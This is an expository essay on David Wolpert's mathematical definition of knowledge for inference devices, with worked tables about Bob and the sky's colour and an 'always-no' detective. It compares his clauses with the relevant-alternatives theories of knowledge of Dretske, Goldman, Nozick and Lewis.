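# Knowing a fact as being able to answer every alternative question about it

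## How the proposal describes a system that asks and answers

A person who knows that the sky is blue can say "yes" when asked whether it is blue and "no" when asked whether it is green. In 2017 David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, based a mathematical definition of knowledge on this ability. Under his definition, which he calls physical knowledge, a system knows a fact if it answers "yes" about the true value, answers "no" about every competing value, and is never wrong. The system may be a person, a computer or a measuring instrument, as long as it has one state that counts as a question and another that counts as an answer.

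Wolpert wanted to repair weak inference, a condition he had proposed earlier. Under that condition, a system can be right every time without ever saying what colour the sky is. On a blue day, for example, "it is not green" and "it is not red" are both correct. The question is whether also requiring a "yes" about the true colour is enough to make correct answers count as knowledge.

### Histories, variables and questions

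The basic object in Wolpert's framework is a history, one complete way the universe could go across all time. He writes U for the set of all histories under consideration and u for a single history. Physics enters only through the choice of U, since someone who accepts certain laws of nature puts into U only the histories that obey them. Usually U is smaller still. In one of Wolpert's examples, a man called Bob wonders about the colour of the sky above Greenwich. U then contains only histories in which Bob and Greenwich both exist, since it makes no sense to ask what Bob knows in a history without him. In each of these histories, Bob also asks himself about some colour and answers as well as he can.

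A history specifies everything that ever happens, so anything one might ask about is a function of the history. For example, the colour of the sky above Greenwich at noon is a function that assigns a colour to each history u. Such a function is a variable, which Wolpert writes as Γ, and "Γ(u) = blue" means that the noon sky is blue in history u. He considers only variables that take at least two different values across U.

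A variable with many values breaks up into yes/no questions, one for each value γ: "does Γ equal γ?" The correct answer in history u is

δ_γ(Γ(u)) = 1 if Γ(u) = γ, and −1 otherwise,

where 1 stands for "yes" and −1 for "no". (The choice of −1 over 0 is a convenience, since a minus sign then turns each answer into its opposite.) If the sky has ten possible colours there are ten such questions, and in any one history exactly one of them has "yes" as its correct answer. Wolpert calls δ_γ a probe.

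The proposal's distinctive step is to treat Bob the same way as the sky. Bob is part of the universe, so a history u that settles the weather also settles which question is in his mind and what he answers. Both are therefore functions of u. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) calls any such pair of functions (X, Y) an "inference device". X(u) is the setup, the state of the system before it answers. We read it as the question put to the system, though it can include much more, such as the direction in which a camera points or the program that a computer runs. Y(u) is the answer, 1 or −1. The definition requires only that both answers occur somewhere in U, and it assumes nothing about how X and Y are related. The device answers the question about γ correctly in history u when Y(u) = δ_γ(Γ(u)).

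Correctness in this sense is different from correlation. Consider a device that, when asked whether the sky is blue, answers "yes" exactly when it is not. Claude Shannon's theory of information measures how far the state of one thing narrows down the state of another. The device does perfectly by that measure, because anyone who knew its answers were reversed could work out the truth from them. Wolpert counts it as wrong every time, because in his framework the value 1 always means "yes".

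### One question in each history

Bob asks one question and gives one answer in each history. A made-up universe of four histories, with two possible colours and two possible questions, is enough to show the consequences.

| History | Sky at noon (Γ) | Bob's question (X) | Bob's answer (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | blue | Is it blue? | yes (1) |
| b | blue | Is it green? | no (−1) |
| c | green | Is it blue? | no (−1) |
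| d | green | Is it green? | yes (1) |

Suppose that history a is the actual one. In it, Bob asks whether the sky is blue and correctly answers "yes". He never asks whether it is green, so nothing in history a determines whether he would have answered that question correctly. That depends on history b, where the sky is also blue but he asks about green. If we change Bob's answer in b to "yes", history a stays exactly the same, but Bob can no longer correctly say that a blue sky is not green. His ability is therefore a pattern across several histories, and every claim the framework makes about what a device can do is about such a pattern.

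The table also shows what it means to set up a device. Putting the question "is it blue?" to Bob narrows the universe to histories a and c, the two in which he asks it. His answer remains open, since he says "yes" in a and "no" in c. An observer's setup should leave the answer open, just as pointing a camera at the sky does not decide what colour the sky is. The user of a device wants a guarantee that the answer matches the truth in every history with that setup.

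Wolpert defends this reliance on several histories by contrasting it with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the view that every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. In that view, as he describes it, each result of an observation belongs to a single history, which is just a point in a set, with no structure of its own. But a scientist who has really observed something could correctly answer any yes/no question about the result if asked, so he reasons that requiring this of an observer excludes no real observation. His proofs depend heavily on this requirement. It is very plausible for a scientist, who can have many different questions in mind about one reading, but an instrument with a fixed output has no questions in mind, so Wolpert has to construct them in some other way.

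### Observing, predicting, remembering and controlling

In his first example, a scientist wants to observe the value of some quantity at a time t₂. At an earlier time t₁ she configures her apparatus. The apparatus then interacts with the quantity, and at a later time t₃ its display shows a result. She reads the display with a question in mind and answers it "yes" or "no". Suppose the display can show any whole number from 0 to 1,000, and it shows 412. She can then answer 1,001 questions, "yes" to "is it 412?" and "no" to the other thousand. The observation succeeds if there is a configuration c such that, for every value γ, her answer Y(u) equals δ_γ(Γ(u)) in all histories u where the apparatus has configuration c and she asks about γ. The same configuration must work for all the questions. Weak inference is less strict. A device weakly infers Γ if, for each value γ, it has some setup under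 which it always answers correctly whether Γ equals γ, and the configuration may differ from one value to the next.

The setup X in this example consists of the configuration at t₁ and the question at t₃, so it does not belong to a single moment. The formal description includes the scientist's question and answer but omits the display, which only carries information into her brain.

Wolpert includes the scientist because, in his view, a display that nobody can interpret is only a pattern that correlates with the thing measured. He imagines a video camera recording a tree as it falls in a forest, with the recording encrypted in a way that the scientist cannot undo. She can watch the whole encrypted video and still not have observed the tree fall. For Wolpert, a state carries meaning only if it lets someone answer questions about something else.

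His second example removes this apparent dependence of instruments on people, because it involves only hardware. The output is a single bit, and the configuration specifies both the question and the measurement. One such device is a thermometer that someone sets to check for ten degrees and that then shows 1 or −1. To ask it about eleven degrees, one has to set it differently, which means looking at a different history. Nothing in the thermometer has to understand the question, because the "question" is our interpretation of one of its states.

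Prediction follows the same plan with the times rearranged. At t₁ the scientist loads a computer with data about the present and a program that simulates what comes next. The event happens at t₂, after t₁, and the computer finishes at t₃. Wolpert does not require t₃ to come before t₂, although one would normally want the forecast before the event. In an example from 2017, the device answers at eleven in the morning whether the sky above Greenwich will be cloudy at noon, but a computer that finishes its simulation of noon at three in the afternoon satisfies the same formulas. Wolpert also says nothing about how the computer works, so the description covers machines of any power, including ones that nobody could build.

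With memory, the event at t₂ comes first. The scientist queries her records at a later time t₁, then reads the response at t₃. For example, she might look up yesterday's weather in a logbook. The formulas stay the same because they relate functions of entire histories to one another and don't depend on the order of the three times.

Control is the odd one out. An observer's setup leaves the variable open and the answer follows the variable, whereas a controller's setup fixes the variable. Wolpert separates two grades of it:

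- A device semi-controls Γ if, for every value γ, some setup forces Γ to equal γ. The device's answer plays no part.
- A device controls Γ if, for every value γ and for each of the two answers, some setup forces δ_γ(Γ) to equal that answer and also makes the device give it.

Someone flipping an unlabelled switch for a lamp in another room can force the lamp on or off, and so semi-controls it, but may not know whether it is now on or off. Wolpert thinks that forcing a variable to some value without knowing which value falls short of full control. Under the second condition, a controller can always answer correctly about what it controls, so any limit he proves on weak inference also applies to control.

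### Where the description came from

Wolpert's interest goes back to his years as a doctoral student in physics. *Inferring the Limits on Reality* (Ananthaswamy, 2015) describes how he met John Wheeler, an eminent Princeton physicist, at a workshop in Santa Fe. Wheeler thought that information might underlie physical reality, and he took Wolpert for a walk to hear his ideas. Wolpert could not later recall exactly what he had said, but it was probably about how anyone manages to predict the physical world. He came to think that every attempt to know something about the world is an attempt to observe, remember, predict or control it, and that these four share a mathematical form.

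Wolpert published an early analysis in *Physical Review E* in 2001. The theory of inference devices followed in the 2007 paper, which he wrote at NASA's Ames Research Center and published in a journal in 2008. That October, the physicist Philippe Binder discussed its theorems in *Nature*. A University of Hawaiʻi at Hilo press release, *UH Hilo’s Binder explains the “Theories of almost everything” in Nature* (2008), compared them to Gödel's limits on mathematical proof and Turing's limits on computation. The definition of knowledge came in the 2017 paper, which Wolpert revised in 2018. His chapter *Theories of knowledge and theories of everything* (Wolpert, 2018) reviewed inference devices and the bounds on what any set of them can know about the universe that contains them. It appeared early in 2018 in *The Map and the Territory* (Wuppuluri and Doria, 2018), a collection on the foundations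 of science.

From the start, Wolpert sought limits on knowledge that hold whatever the laws of physics turn out to be. He did not want them to depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of light. As Scientific American explained, his main result assumes almost nothing about physics and sets no limit on a device's computing power; the device only has to exist inside the universe it is asked about.

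This aim explains why the description is so minimal. Each feature he might have added to the definition of a device, such as a location in space or a rule that answers come after questions, would have narrowed the class of things his limits apply to. He left these features out and accepted that the definition would cover some strange cases. For example, it allows the entire universe, across all of time, to be a single inference device.

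A thin description is also enough for a proof of impossibility. If every system that knows a fact must meet some condition, and no system can meet it for a certain variable, then no system can know that variable's value. Wolpert proposed weak inference as such a necessary condition for knowing, but popular accounts treated it as sufficient. Ananthaswamy wrote in 2015 that a device whose answer about the clouds is always correct, whatever the clouds are doing, knows whether there are clouds. Two years later Wolpert argued that a device can weakly infer a variable without knowing its value, because the correct answers that weak inference guarantees might all be "no".

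## The definition of knowledge, clause by clause

Wolpert (2017) added two conditions to weak inference in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* to exclude devices whose correct answers are all "no". The result is physical knowledge, which he defines exactly in Definition 11.

The definition concerns a device (X, Y), a variable Γ, one of its values γ, and a set W of histories, which can be any subset of U. W is the scope of the knowledge, so the device knows that Γ = γ *over W*. A rule ξ links values to questions by assigning one of the device's setups to each possible value of Γ, and that setup counts as asking about the value. Formally, ξ(γ) is the set of all histories in which the device has the setup assigned to γ. For example, ξ(blue) might be the set of all histories in which Bob asks himself whether the sky is blue.

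The device knows that Γ = γ over W if at least one rule ξ meets three conditions:

- (i) For every value γ′ of Γ and every history u in ξ(γ′), Y(u) = δ_γ′(Γ(u)).
- (ii) ξ(γ) ∩ W is not empty, and Y(u) = 1 for every u in it.
- (iii) For every value γ′ other than γ, ξ(γ′) ∩ W is not empty, and Y(u) = −1 for every u in it.

The sign ∩ stands for the histories that two sets have in common. Clause (i) is weak inference, written with ξ, which means that each value has a setup under which the device answers correctly throughout U. Clause (ii) requires that W contain at least one history in which the device has the setup for γ, and that the answer be "yes" in all such histories in W. Clause (iii) requires the same for every competing value, with "no" as the answer.

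Clause (i) connects the answers to the actual colour of the sky. Clauses (ii) and (iii) restrict only the answers, so a device could satisfy both over a set W in which the sky is always green and still answer "blue".

With two colours, a device can satisfy clause (i) without ever confirming the true one, if it asks about blue only under green skies and about green only under blue ones, and answers "no" each time. Such an always-no device fails clause (ii), since it has no setup that goes with a correct "yes". Clause (iii) excludes the opposite case. Suppose a woman asks herself "is it blue?" only under blue skies and "is it green?" only under green ones, and always correctly answers "yes". (Every device must also answer "no" somewhere in U, so suppose she does so on other subjects, under skies of both colours.) She meets clauses (i) and (ii) over the histories with a blue sky, but she fails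 clause (iii) because she never says of a blue sky that it isn't green.

Wolpert makes little use of clause (iii) in his proofs. He included it because he wanted to show that a system can know a fact without knowing what follows from it, and that result is more significant under a stricter definition.

### Why knowledge has a scope

Wolpert's first reason for the set W is that nobody can know that the sky is blue in all histories, because in some of them it has another colour. His second is that Bob asks only one question in each history, so W has to include histories in which the sky is the same but the question differs.

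The definition has some consequences that Wolpert does not draw. No device knows anything over a single history. If W contained only one history u, then ξ(blue) ∩ W and ξ(green) ∩ W would both have to consist of u, and the answer in u would have to be both "yes" and "no". Removing histories from W can also destroy knowledge, since clause (iii) fails if we remove the only history in which Bob asks about green. So can adding histories, for instance one where the sky is green and Bob correctly says that it isn't blue. Whether Bob knows something therefore depends on which other histories we group with the actual one.

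Clause (i) also applies outside W. Wolpert's reason is that a device's user has no prior grounds for expecting the actual history to lie in W. A guarantee that holds only inside W is useless to someone who can't tell whether she is inside it. Suppose a thermometer is accurate only at normal air pressure and its owner has no barometer. When it shows ten degrees, she can't tell whether to believe it, even if the pressure is normal.

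She would be in a better position if she already knew that the pressure was normal. The choice of U reflects the prior knowledge an agent may rely on, so we would leave the histories with abnormal pressure out of U, and the thermometer would no longer have to be right in them. W describes circumstances she may be unaware of.

### Bob and the sky over Greenwich

Wolpert illustrates the definition with Bob and the sky over Greenwich. At time t, the sky there is blue and cloudless, and the sun is less than 15 degrees above the horizon. At time t′, which may equal t, Bob asks himself what colour the sky is at t. A colour here is a class of distributions of light intensity over the visible wavelengths, and every possible sky belongs to exactly one class.

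Wolpert assumes that for every colour there is some history in which Bob asks about it. W is the set of all histories in which the sky at t is blue and cloudless, with a low sun.

Three colours are enough to show how the clauses work. Each box in the following table stands for one history, and we suppose that the blue skies are all cloudless with a low sun.

| | Bob asks "is it blue?" | Bob asks "is it green?" | Bob asks "is it red?" |
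|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sky (W) | yes | no | no |
| Green sky | no | yes | no |
| Red sky | no | no | yes |

Each column is one question, and clause (i) requires Bob to answer it correctly under every sky. Clauses (ii) and (iii) require him to say "yes" in the first box of the top row and "no" in the other two. He does all of this, so he knows that the sky is blue over W. By the same reasoning, he knows that it is green over the middle row and red over the bottom row.

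Bob does not have to know that the sun is low, even though it is low in every history in W. To know the sun's height, he would have to answer a question about it, and that would happen in histories other than those in the table. W can still contain those histories, because the state of the sky doesn't depend on what Bob asks.

Wolpert lists three conditions that the definition places on Bob: in some history in W he asks about blue, he answers "yes" in that history, and he would have answered "no" if he had asked about any other colour under the same sky. All three concern the top row. The list omits clause (i), which the definition also requires. The omission matters for a different Bob, who has spent his life indoors and is convinced that the sky is always blue.

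| | Bob asks "is it blue?" | Bob asks "is it green?" | Bob asks "is it red?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sky (W) | yes | no | no |
| Green sky | yes | no | no |
| Red sky | yes | no | no |

His top row is the same as before, so he meets the three listed conditions. But he fails clause (i), because he would still say the sky is blue if it were green. If the definition didn't require him to be correct outside W, a fixed opinion would count as knowledge whenever it happened to be true.

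Bob may need equipment, such as an automatic camera that he has to aim at Greenwich. Definition 11 then allows ξ to assign one camera setting to blue and a different one to green. Like weak inference, it does not require one setting to work for every question.

### Differences between the wording and the formulas

Wolpert introduces the definition with an informal description that differs from the formal clauses. The description requires that for *every* value γ there be some history in W in which the device has a setup for asking about γ and answers "yes". Formal clause (ii) requires a "yes" only about the value the device is supposed to know.

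The formal version must be the right one. If the sky is blue throughout W, a device that said "yes" about green somewhere in W would be wrong, and clause (i) forbids wrong answers. The informal description, taken literally, would therefore make it impossible to know that the sky is blue over a set of histories in which it is always blue. A few sentences later, Wolpert instead describes the requirement as a "yes" about *some* colour c, which agrees with clause (ii).

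The two versions also differ in how many "no" answers they require. Wolpert's verbal definition requires at least one correct "no" about some colour in W. The formula requires a "no" for every colour other than the known one, so if there are ten colours, clause (iii) covers nine values.

But those nine values need not have nine setups, because the definition allows ξ to assign the same setup to several of them. If the possible values are again the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000, and the true value is 412, a device with only two setups can know this value. Under one setup, it answers "yes" when the value is 412 and "no" otherwise. The other setup occurs only when the value is 412, and under it the device answers "no". That "no" correctly answers "is it 0?", "is it 1?" and every other question about a wrong value, so ξ can assign this setup to all thousand wrong values. The device meets all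 three clauses over the histories in which the value is 412.

This freedom comes from the words "at least one rule ξ". A device knows a fact if its answers are correct under *some* way of reading its setups as questions, even if nobody would interpret the setups that way.

### Two tests of the definition

The two tests below are this report's own, not Wolpert's. They show how little a device needs to satisfy the definition when ξ can be chosen so freely.

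The first starts from an always-no device with two colours. In the table, a dash means that U contains no such history. The device is sometimes idle and then answers "yes", which meets the requirement that every inference device answer "yes" in at least one history.

| | Asks "is it blue?" | Asks "is it green?" | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sky | – | no | yes |
| Green sky | no | – | yes |

The device weakly infers the colour, since both of its answers to actual questions are correct. It knows neither colour, because it has no setup that goes with a correct "yes". Being idle can't be treated as the question "is it blue?", because the answer would be wrong under a green sky, or as "is it green?", because the answer would be wrong under a blue sky.

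If we remove the history in which the device is idle under a green sky, the other three histories stay the same. But the device is now idle only when the sky is blue, so its "yes" then correctly answers "is it blue?". Let W be the two blue-sky histories, ξ(blue) the idle setup, and ξ(green) the setup that asks about green. Clause (i) holds because both answers are correct. The "yes" satisfies clause (ii) and the "no" satisfies clause (iii), so under Definition 11 the device knows that the sky is blue.

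This is a poor candidate for knowledge. The device may be a machine whose lamp stays lit while nobody is using it, and it acquired its knowledge because we removed a possibility. Anyone who knew U could work out from the idle state that the sky is blue, but the setup alone already settles the colour. The answer adds nothing, although the definition is supposed to be about answers. The woman who says "yes" to every question she asks about the sky also meets the definition if she turns to other subjects, and answers "no", only under a blue sky.

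Wolpert admitted a similar weakness in weak inference. A device gets credit for a correct answer even if its setup would naturally count as a different question, so it can be right by accident. Clause (i) brings this weakness into the definition of knowledge, and clauses (ii) and (iii) do not remove it.

The second test uses the competent Bob's table with four of its nine histories removed. Bob still asks about blue under all three skies, but he asks about green and red only when the sky is blue.

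| | Bob asks "is it blue?" | Bob asks "is it green?" | Bob asks "is it red?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sky (W) | yes | no | no |
| Green sky | no | – | – |
| Red sky | no | – | – |

All five answers are correct and the top row is complete, so Bob knows that the sky is blue over W. But he could answer the questions about green and red correctly without looking up, by always saying "no" to them. Clause (iii) was meant to ensure that he can rule out the competing colours one at a time, but here he satisfies it without any ability to recognise them.

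This case is less troubling than the idle machine, because Bob's answer to "is it blue?" depends on the sky and is right under all three colours. That column alone makes it reasonable to say that he knows the sky is blue. But he cannot know that the sky is green, because no setup gives him a correct "yes" about green, so he fails clause (ii) for that value whatever we choose as W. Weak inference applies to the variable as a whole, but a device can know one of its values and be unable to know any other.

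### Making the questions independent of the truth

Both devices depend on a link between the question and the color of the sky. The machine is idle only under a blue sky, and Bob asks about green only when the sky isn't green. A short theorem, also original to this text, shows what happens if we forbid such links.

Suppose a device weakly infers Γ using ξ. Suppose also that every question can arise whatever the truth is. That is, for any values γ and γ′, equal or not, there is a history u in ξ(γ′) with Γ(u) = γ. Then for every value γ, the device knows that Γ = γ over W_γ, the set of all histories in which Γ has that value.

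The proof takes one step for each clause:

- Clause (i) holds because the device weakly infers Γ by using ξ.
- For clause (ii), independence guarantees that ξ(γ) ∩ W_γ is not empty. In every history of this set the true value is γ, so the correct answer to the question about γ is "yes", and by clause (i) the device gives it.
- For clause (iii), take any other value γ′. Independence guarantees that ξ(γ′) ∩ W_γ is not empty. The true value there is γ and not γ′, so the correct answer is "no", and the device gives it.

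In the tables, independence means that every box is filled in the columns that ξ uses. If those columns are full and the answers are correct, each row must contain one "yes" and "no" everywhere else. Weak inference is then enough, and clauses (ii) and (iii) follow from it. For a narrower scope, such as a cloudless blue sky with a low sun, every question must also arise somewhere within that scope.

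Wolpert uses a condition of the same form elsewhere. He calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one can occur with every setup of the other, and he needs this condition to prove that two such devices cannot both infer each other. The theorem applies the same idea to a device's questions and the variable they are about.

Wolpert had also come close to this repair in 2007, when he defined a "self-aware device". Such a device has a third function, Q(u), which specifies the question it is trying to answer in history u. He required that each question be answered "yes" in some history and "no" in another. If the device is also infallible, meaning that it always answers its own question correctly, it must correctly say "yes" to each of its questions in some history. It therefore cannot be an always-no device for those questions. Definition 11 does not require that both answers occur.

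With only two colours, the requirement is enough for the theorem, provided that the setup consists only of the question. "Is it green?" can receive a correct "no" only under a blue sky, so Bob must ask it under a blue sky in some history. With three colours, the requirement is too weak. Suppose Bob asks about blue under blue and green skies, about green under green and red skies, and about red under red and blue skies. Each question receives both answers and Bob is always right, but he never asks about green when the sky is blue. He therefore doesn't know that the sky is blue over the histories in which it is blue.

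Another alternative in the 2007 paper avoids comparing questions across histories. Wolpert imagines a set of devices, one for each possible value of the variable. When all of them have the right setup, the device for the true value answers "yes" and all the others answer "no", in the same history. This joint setup must also leave every value of the variable possible. A row of lamps labelled with colours would work this way, with only the "blue" lamp lit under a blue sky. Wolpert did not adopt this version because one set of devices would have to serve for variables with different ranges of values. The row of lamps could be used for temperatures only with a further rule matching lamps to temperatures.

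Requiring independence would exclude knowledge gained through control. Someone who controls a lamp can turn it on, ask herself whether it is on, and answer "yes", or turn it on, ask whether it is off, and answer "no". Under Definition 11, these two setups are enough for her to know that the lamp is on over the histories in which it is on. But neither setup can occur while the lamp is off, since both include turning it on. If the definition required independence, she would not know that the lamp is on.

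Wolpert would not have welcomed this result, because he wanted the definition to cover control. He therefore allows Γ to vary within W and its value to depend on the device's question. He also mentions interactions like those in quantum mechanics, in which an instrument affects the system it observes, and independence can rule these out too. We can exclude fewer cases by separating the question from the rest of the setup, as in a self-aware device, and requiring only the question to be independent. The woman can ask "is it on?" whether she has turned the lamp on or off, so her questions are independent of the lamp even though her actions are not. The definition would then have to specify which part of a setup is the question, which Wolpert's minimal description of a device does not do.

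Strong inference is a different way to strengthen weak inference, and it concerns a whole function from inputs to outputs. Let S be the input and T the output, both as functions of the history. A device strongly infers (S, T) if, for every input s and every output value t, it has a setup that forces S to equal s and guarantees a correct answer to "does T equal t?". Wolpert uses this to define what it means for one device to emulate another, much as a universal Turing machine can emulate any other computer. Strong inference is transitive, which weak inference in general is not, and no two devices can strongly infer each other. When each input has only one possible output, strong inference also forces some "yes" answers, because fixing the input fixes the output and the device must answer "yes" when asked about that output. But strong inference requires control over the input, and an astronomer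 who knows the position of a star has no such control.

### Work since 2018

Wolpert proved a few rules for physical knowledge, including that a device knows a yes/no statement to be false exactly when it knows the negation of the statement to be true. He left it to future work to find a complete set of axioms equivalent to the definition. Logicians have such axioms for Kripke structures, the standard models in which a person knows whatever holds in every world she considers possible. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such axioms for physical knowledge.

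He also suggested several extensions, including one to common knowledge, where everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on, and one that uses probabilities. He already had a measure of accuracy for weak inference, which takes the device's result under its best setup for each question about Γ and averages these results over all the questions. When every history has nonzero probability, the measure reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when the device weakly infers the variable. An always-no device can therefore score 1, so a measure of knowledge would need something more to capture clauses (ii) and (iii).

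Wolpert's most developed extension deals with error. A device *claims* a value γ over W if, for some ξ, it answers "yes" whenever it has the setup for γ in W and "no" whenever it has the setup for any other value. The claim can be false, as when the indoor Bob claims that the sky is blue over the histories in which it is green. Given a measure of distance between colours, his error is the distance between blue and green, or less if some other ξ lets him claim a colour nearer to green. Wolpert hoped to combine this with probabilities and study a device's expected error. However, the definition he sketched does not require any of the questions to arise in W, so a device that has none of the relevant setups there claims every value at once.

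In the abstract of his 2018 chapter, Wolpert does not mention physical knowledge.

Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026), in *The View from Within*, study what observers made of classical particles can learn by interacting with other systems. They cite Wolpert's limits on inference and compare part of their model to his self-aware devices, but they define knowing without questions. An observer's record is the value of some variable of its own physical state, and the observer knows a property if the record entails that property. For example, if an interaction leaves the observer's position at 0 only when the object's position was 0 beforehand, an observer whose record is 0 knows that the object was at 0.

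Gonda and colleagues do not require the observer to answer anything, so they avoid the problem of a device that says only "no". However, a record alone does not determine what the observer knows, because inferring the object's position from it also requires knowing how the two systems interacted and what states the observer's equipment could have started in. So they must also assume that the observer has this background information, which need not be part of the record.

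## Knowing by ruling out alternatives

Several philosophical accounts of knowledge since 1970 hold that someone knows a fact because she can exclude the alternatives to it. Like the observers in Gonda and colleagues' work, she doesn't have to answer questions. The always-no device is a good test of these accounts because it excludes an alternative every time it answers, yet seems not to know the answer.

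### Four suspects

Suppose exactly one of four people, Anna, Ben, Clara and Dan, stole a painting. A detective who learns that it wasn't Anna, Ben or Clara knows that Dan is the thief, although she has learned nothing directly about him. If she had learned only that it wasn't Anna, she would still have three suspects.

Now take an always-no detective. The table works like the earlier ones, with a dash for a history that U does not contain. (Like the idle device, he also answers "yes" when he is off duty, whoever the thief is.)

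| Thief | "Was it Anna?" | "Was it Ben?" | "Was it Clara?" | "Was it Dan?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | – | no | no | no |
| Ben | no | – | no | no |
| Clara | no | no | – | no |
| Dan | no | no | no | – |

This detective weakly infers who the thief is, because he has a question about each suspect and answers it correctly whenever he asks it. The three correct answers in the bottom row together identify Dan, but each box is a separate history, so the detective never has all three. If Dan is the thief and the detective asks about Anna, he has one correct "no" and three suspects left, since the other two answers belong to histories that did not happen.

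"He can rule out every alternative" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that for each innocent suspect there is some history in which he rules that person out, or that there is one history in which he rules out all of them. Weak inference guarantees only the first, but to identify the thief he has to rule out everyone else in the same history.

The difference disappears when there are only two suspects. If only Anna or Dan could have done it, "it wasn't Anna" leaves Dan, so one correct "no" is enough to identify the thief. The detective still fails clause (ii) of Wolpert's definition because he never names Dan. The only dispute in this case is whether knowing requires a "yes".

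The philosophers discussed next all wrote before Wolpert proposed inference devices. The claims below about the detective apply their definitions and are not published results.

### Zebras, barns and twins

A visitor to a zoo sees black-and-white striped animals in a pen marked "Zebra". We would ordinarily say she knows that they are zebras, although a skilfully painted mule would look the same to her. The example comes from Fred Dretske's 1970 paper *Epistemic Operators* (reprinted as Dretske, 2016). He argued that she has to rule out only the relevant alternatives, those that might have come about in the existing circumstances if the actual state of affairs had not. If the zebras had been elsewhere, the pen would have held some other animal or none, but not a painted mule. Stine (1976) agreed that in an honest zoo the disguise is not a relevant hypothesis, so a visitor need not search for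 a paint can or try paint remover on the animal.

Dretske held that we rule out alternatives with evidence. To know that the animals are zebras, the visitor needs a "conclusive reason", one that she would not have had if they had not been zebras. *Tell Me Something I Don't Know*, an introduction to the theory of knowledge, applies this to her visual experience, which she would not have had if nothing, or some other zoo animal, had been in front of her. Dretske also required her to base her belief on this reason. In 1981 he compared knowing a fact to a warehouse being empty. A dusty warehouse is still empty if it contains nothing of the kinds that matter. Likewise, someone knows a fact if her evidence eliminates every alternative that matters.

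The always-no detective lacks a conclusive reason to think that Dan is the thief. If Ben had stolen the painting, the detective could still have asked about Anna and said "no". He does have a conclusive reason to think that Anna is innocent, because in U he never asks about her when she is guilty. So if he also believes that she is innocent, Dretske would say he knows that, but not who stole the painting.

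Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, gave a case in which the disguise does matter. Henry is driving through the countryside and correctly identifies a barn. His eyesight is excellent and he has time to look. Unknown to him, the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road, though he has just arrived and hasn't passed any of them. We would have said that he knew it was a barn, but once we hear about the façades we are inclined to take this back, even though his belief, his evidence and the barn haven't changed. According to Goldman, the possibility that Henry is looking at a fake exists everywhere, but the façades make it relevant.

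Goldman asked how near the façades have to be, and whether it would matter if they stood only in Sweden, or if a single one had once stood there and was now gone. He saw two possible views: either the meaning of "know" includes rules that pick out the relevant alternatives in any situation, or it doesn't and the choice depends partly on what the speaker happens to have in mind. He found the second view more attractive but remained officially neutral, so his theory does not settle whether sceptics are right.

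Goldman's account of ruling out is more definite. Sam sees Judy in the street and takes her to be Judy, but she has an identical twin called Trudy. If he would also have taken Trudy to be Judy, and Trudy is a relevant alternative, he doesn't know that it is Judy. Goldman then noticed that this test is too strict. Oscar sees a dachshund and believes that it is a dog. Wolves visit the field, and he tends to mistake them for dogs, so in a relevant alternative he would wrongly believe that he was seeing a dog. But confusing a wolf with an Alsatian doesn't show that he can't recognise a dachshund. Goldman therefore counted only alternatives that would produce the same belief through an experience that was the same in every way relevant to that belief. A wolf looks very different from a dachshund, so it doesn't affect what Oscar knows.

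Goldman's definition covers only simple perceptual knowledge, but we can apply its two main requirements to the always-no detective. He fails both because he has no belief that Dan is guilty, and because he is in the same state whether the thief is Ben, Clara or Dan, so he cannot tell these cases apart.

### Belief that follows the truth

Robert Nozick took a different route in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). He had no separate list of relevant alternatives and used four conditions for a person to know that p:

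1. p is true.
2. She believes that p.
3. If p were not true, she would not believe that p.
4. If p were true, she would believe that p.

The last two conditions make her belief "track" the truth. Nozick meant condition 4 to cover situations slightly different from the actual one in which p is still true, so it isn't redundant when p is in fact true. Condition 3 concerns the situations where p is false that are most like the actual one. She therefore has to rule out only these nearby alternatives, which means not believing p in them. Painted mules are not a nearby alternative in an ordinary zoo, but a façade is in Henry's district.

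Nozick also had to keep the person's method of forming the belief fixed. A grandmother can see that her grandson is well when he visits. If he were ill, her family would tell her that he was well to spare her worry, so she would still believe it. She still knows that he is well, because only what she would believe by looking at him matters.

Let p be "Dan stole the painting". The always-no detective meets condition 3 because he never believes anyone guilty, so he would not believe Dan guilty if Dan were innocent. He fails conditions 2 and 4. A system can avoid false "yes" answers by always answering "no", so the definition must also require it to accept the truth. Nozick's condition 4 adds this requirement, much as Wolpert's clause (ii) does.

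Nozick's and Wolpert's conditions treat the competing answers differently. Under Nozick's, a witness who saw Dan take the painting can know that he did it without ever having thought about Anna. Wolpert's clause (iii) requires some history in which the witness asks about Anna and says "no". It is reasonable to expect this of a witness who understands that there was only one thief, but Nozick does not require it for knowledge.

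### Knowing without believing the answer

Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, came closest to the idea that knowing simply is ruling out alternatives. In his account, a person knows that p if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which p is false, except those that the people talking about her knowledge are properly ignoring. Her evidence eliminates a possibility if her perceptual experience and memory would differ in that possibility from what they actually are. She doesn't have to put this evidence into words or argue from it.

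Lewis illustrated this with his cat, Possum. When he looks round his study and sees no cat, he eliminates the possibilities in which Possum is in plain view. He can never eliminate the possibility that a demon has made Possum invisible on the desk, but he can usually ignore it. Possum might also have jumped into an open drawer before Lewis closed it. In many contexts Lewis may ignore this too and still know that the cat isn't in the study. But he would know it better if he had checked the drawers, because his knowledge would then depend less on ignoring possibilities.

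Most of the paper is about which possibilities we may ignore. Lewis listed several rules:

- We may never ignore what is actually the case.
- We may not ignore a possibility to which the person gives, or ought to give, enough credence. When a mistake would be disastrous, even a little may be enough.
- If two possibilities resemble each other in a conspicuous way and we may not ignore one of them, we may not ignore the other.
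- We may usually assume that perception, memory and testimony are working, that samples are representative and that the best explanation is the true one. We may also usually ignore what everyone around us ignores.
- If we are paying attention to a possibility, we are not ignoring it.

The rule about resemblance explains Henry's ignorance, since the possibility that he is looking at one of the façades in his district closely resembles his actual situation. It also explains why nobody knows in advance that their lottery ticket will lose. One ticket will win, and we may not ignore that possibility because it is actual. The possibilities in which other tickets win are just like it, so we may not ignore them either.

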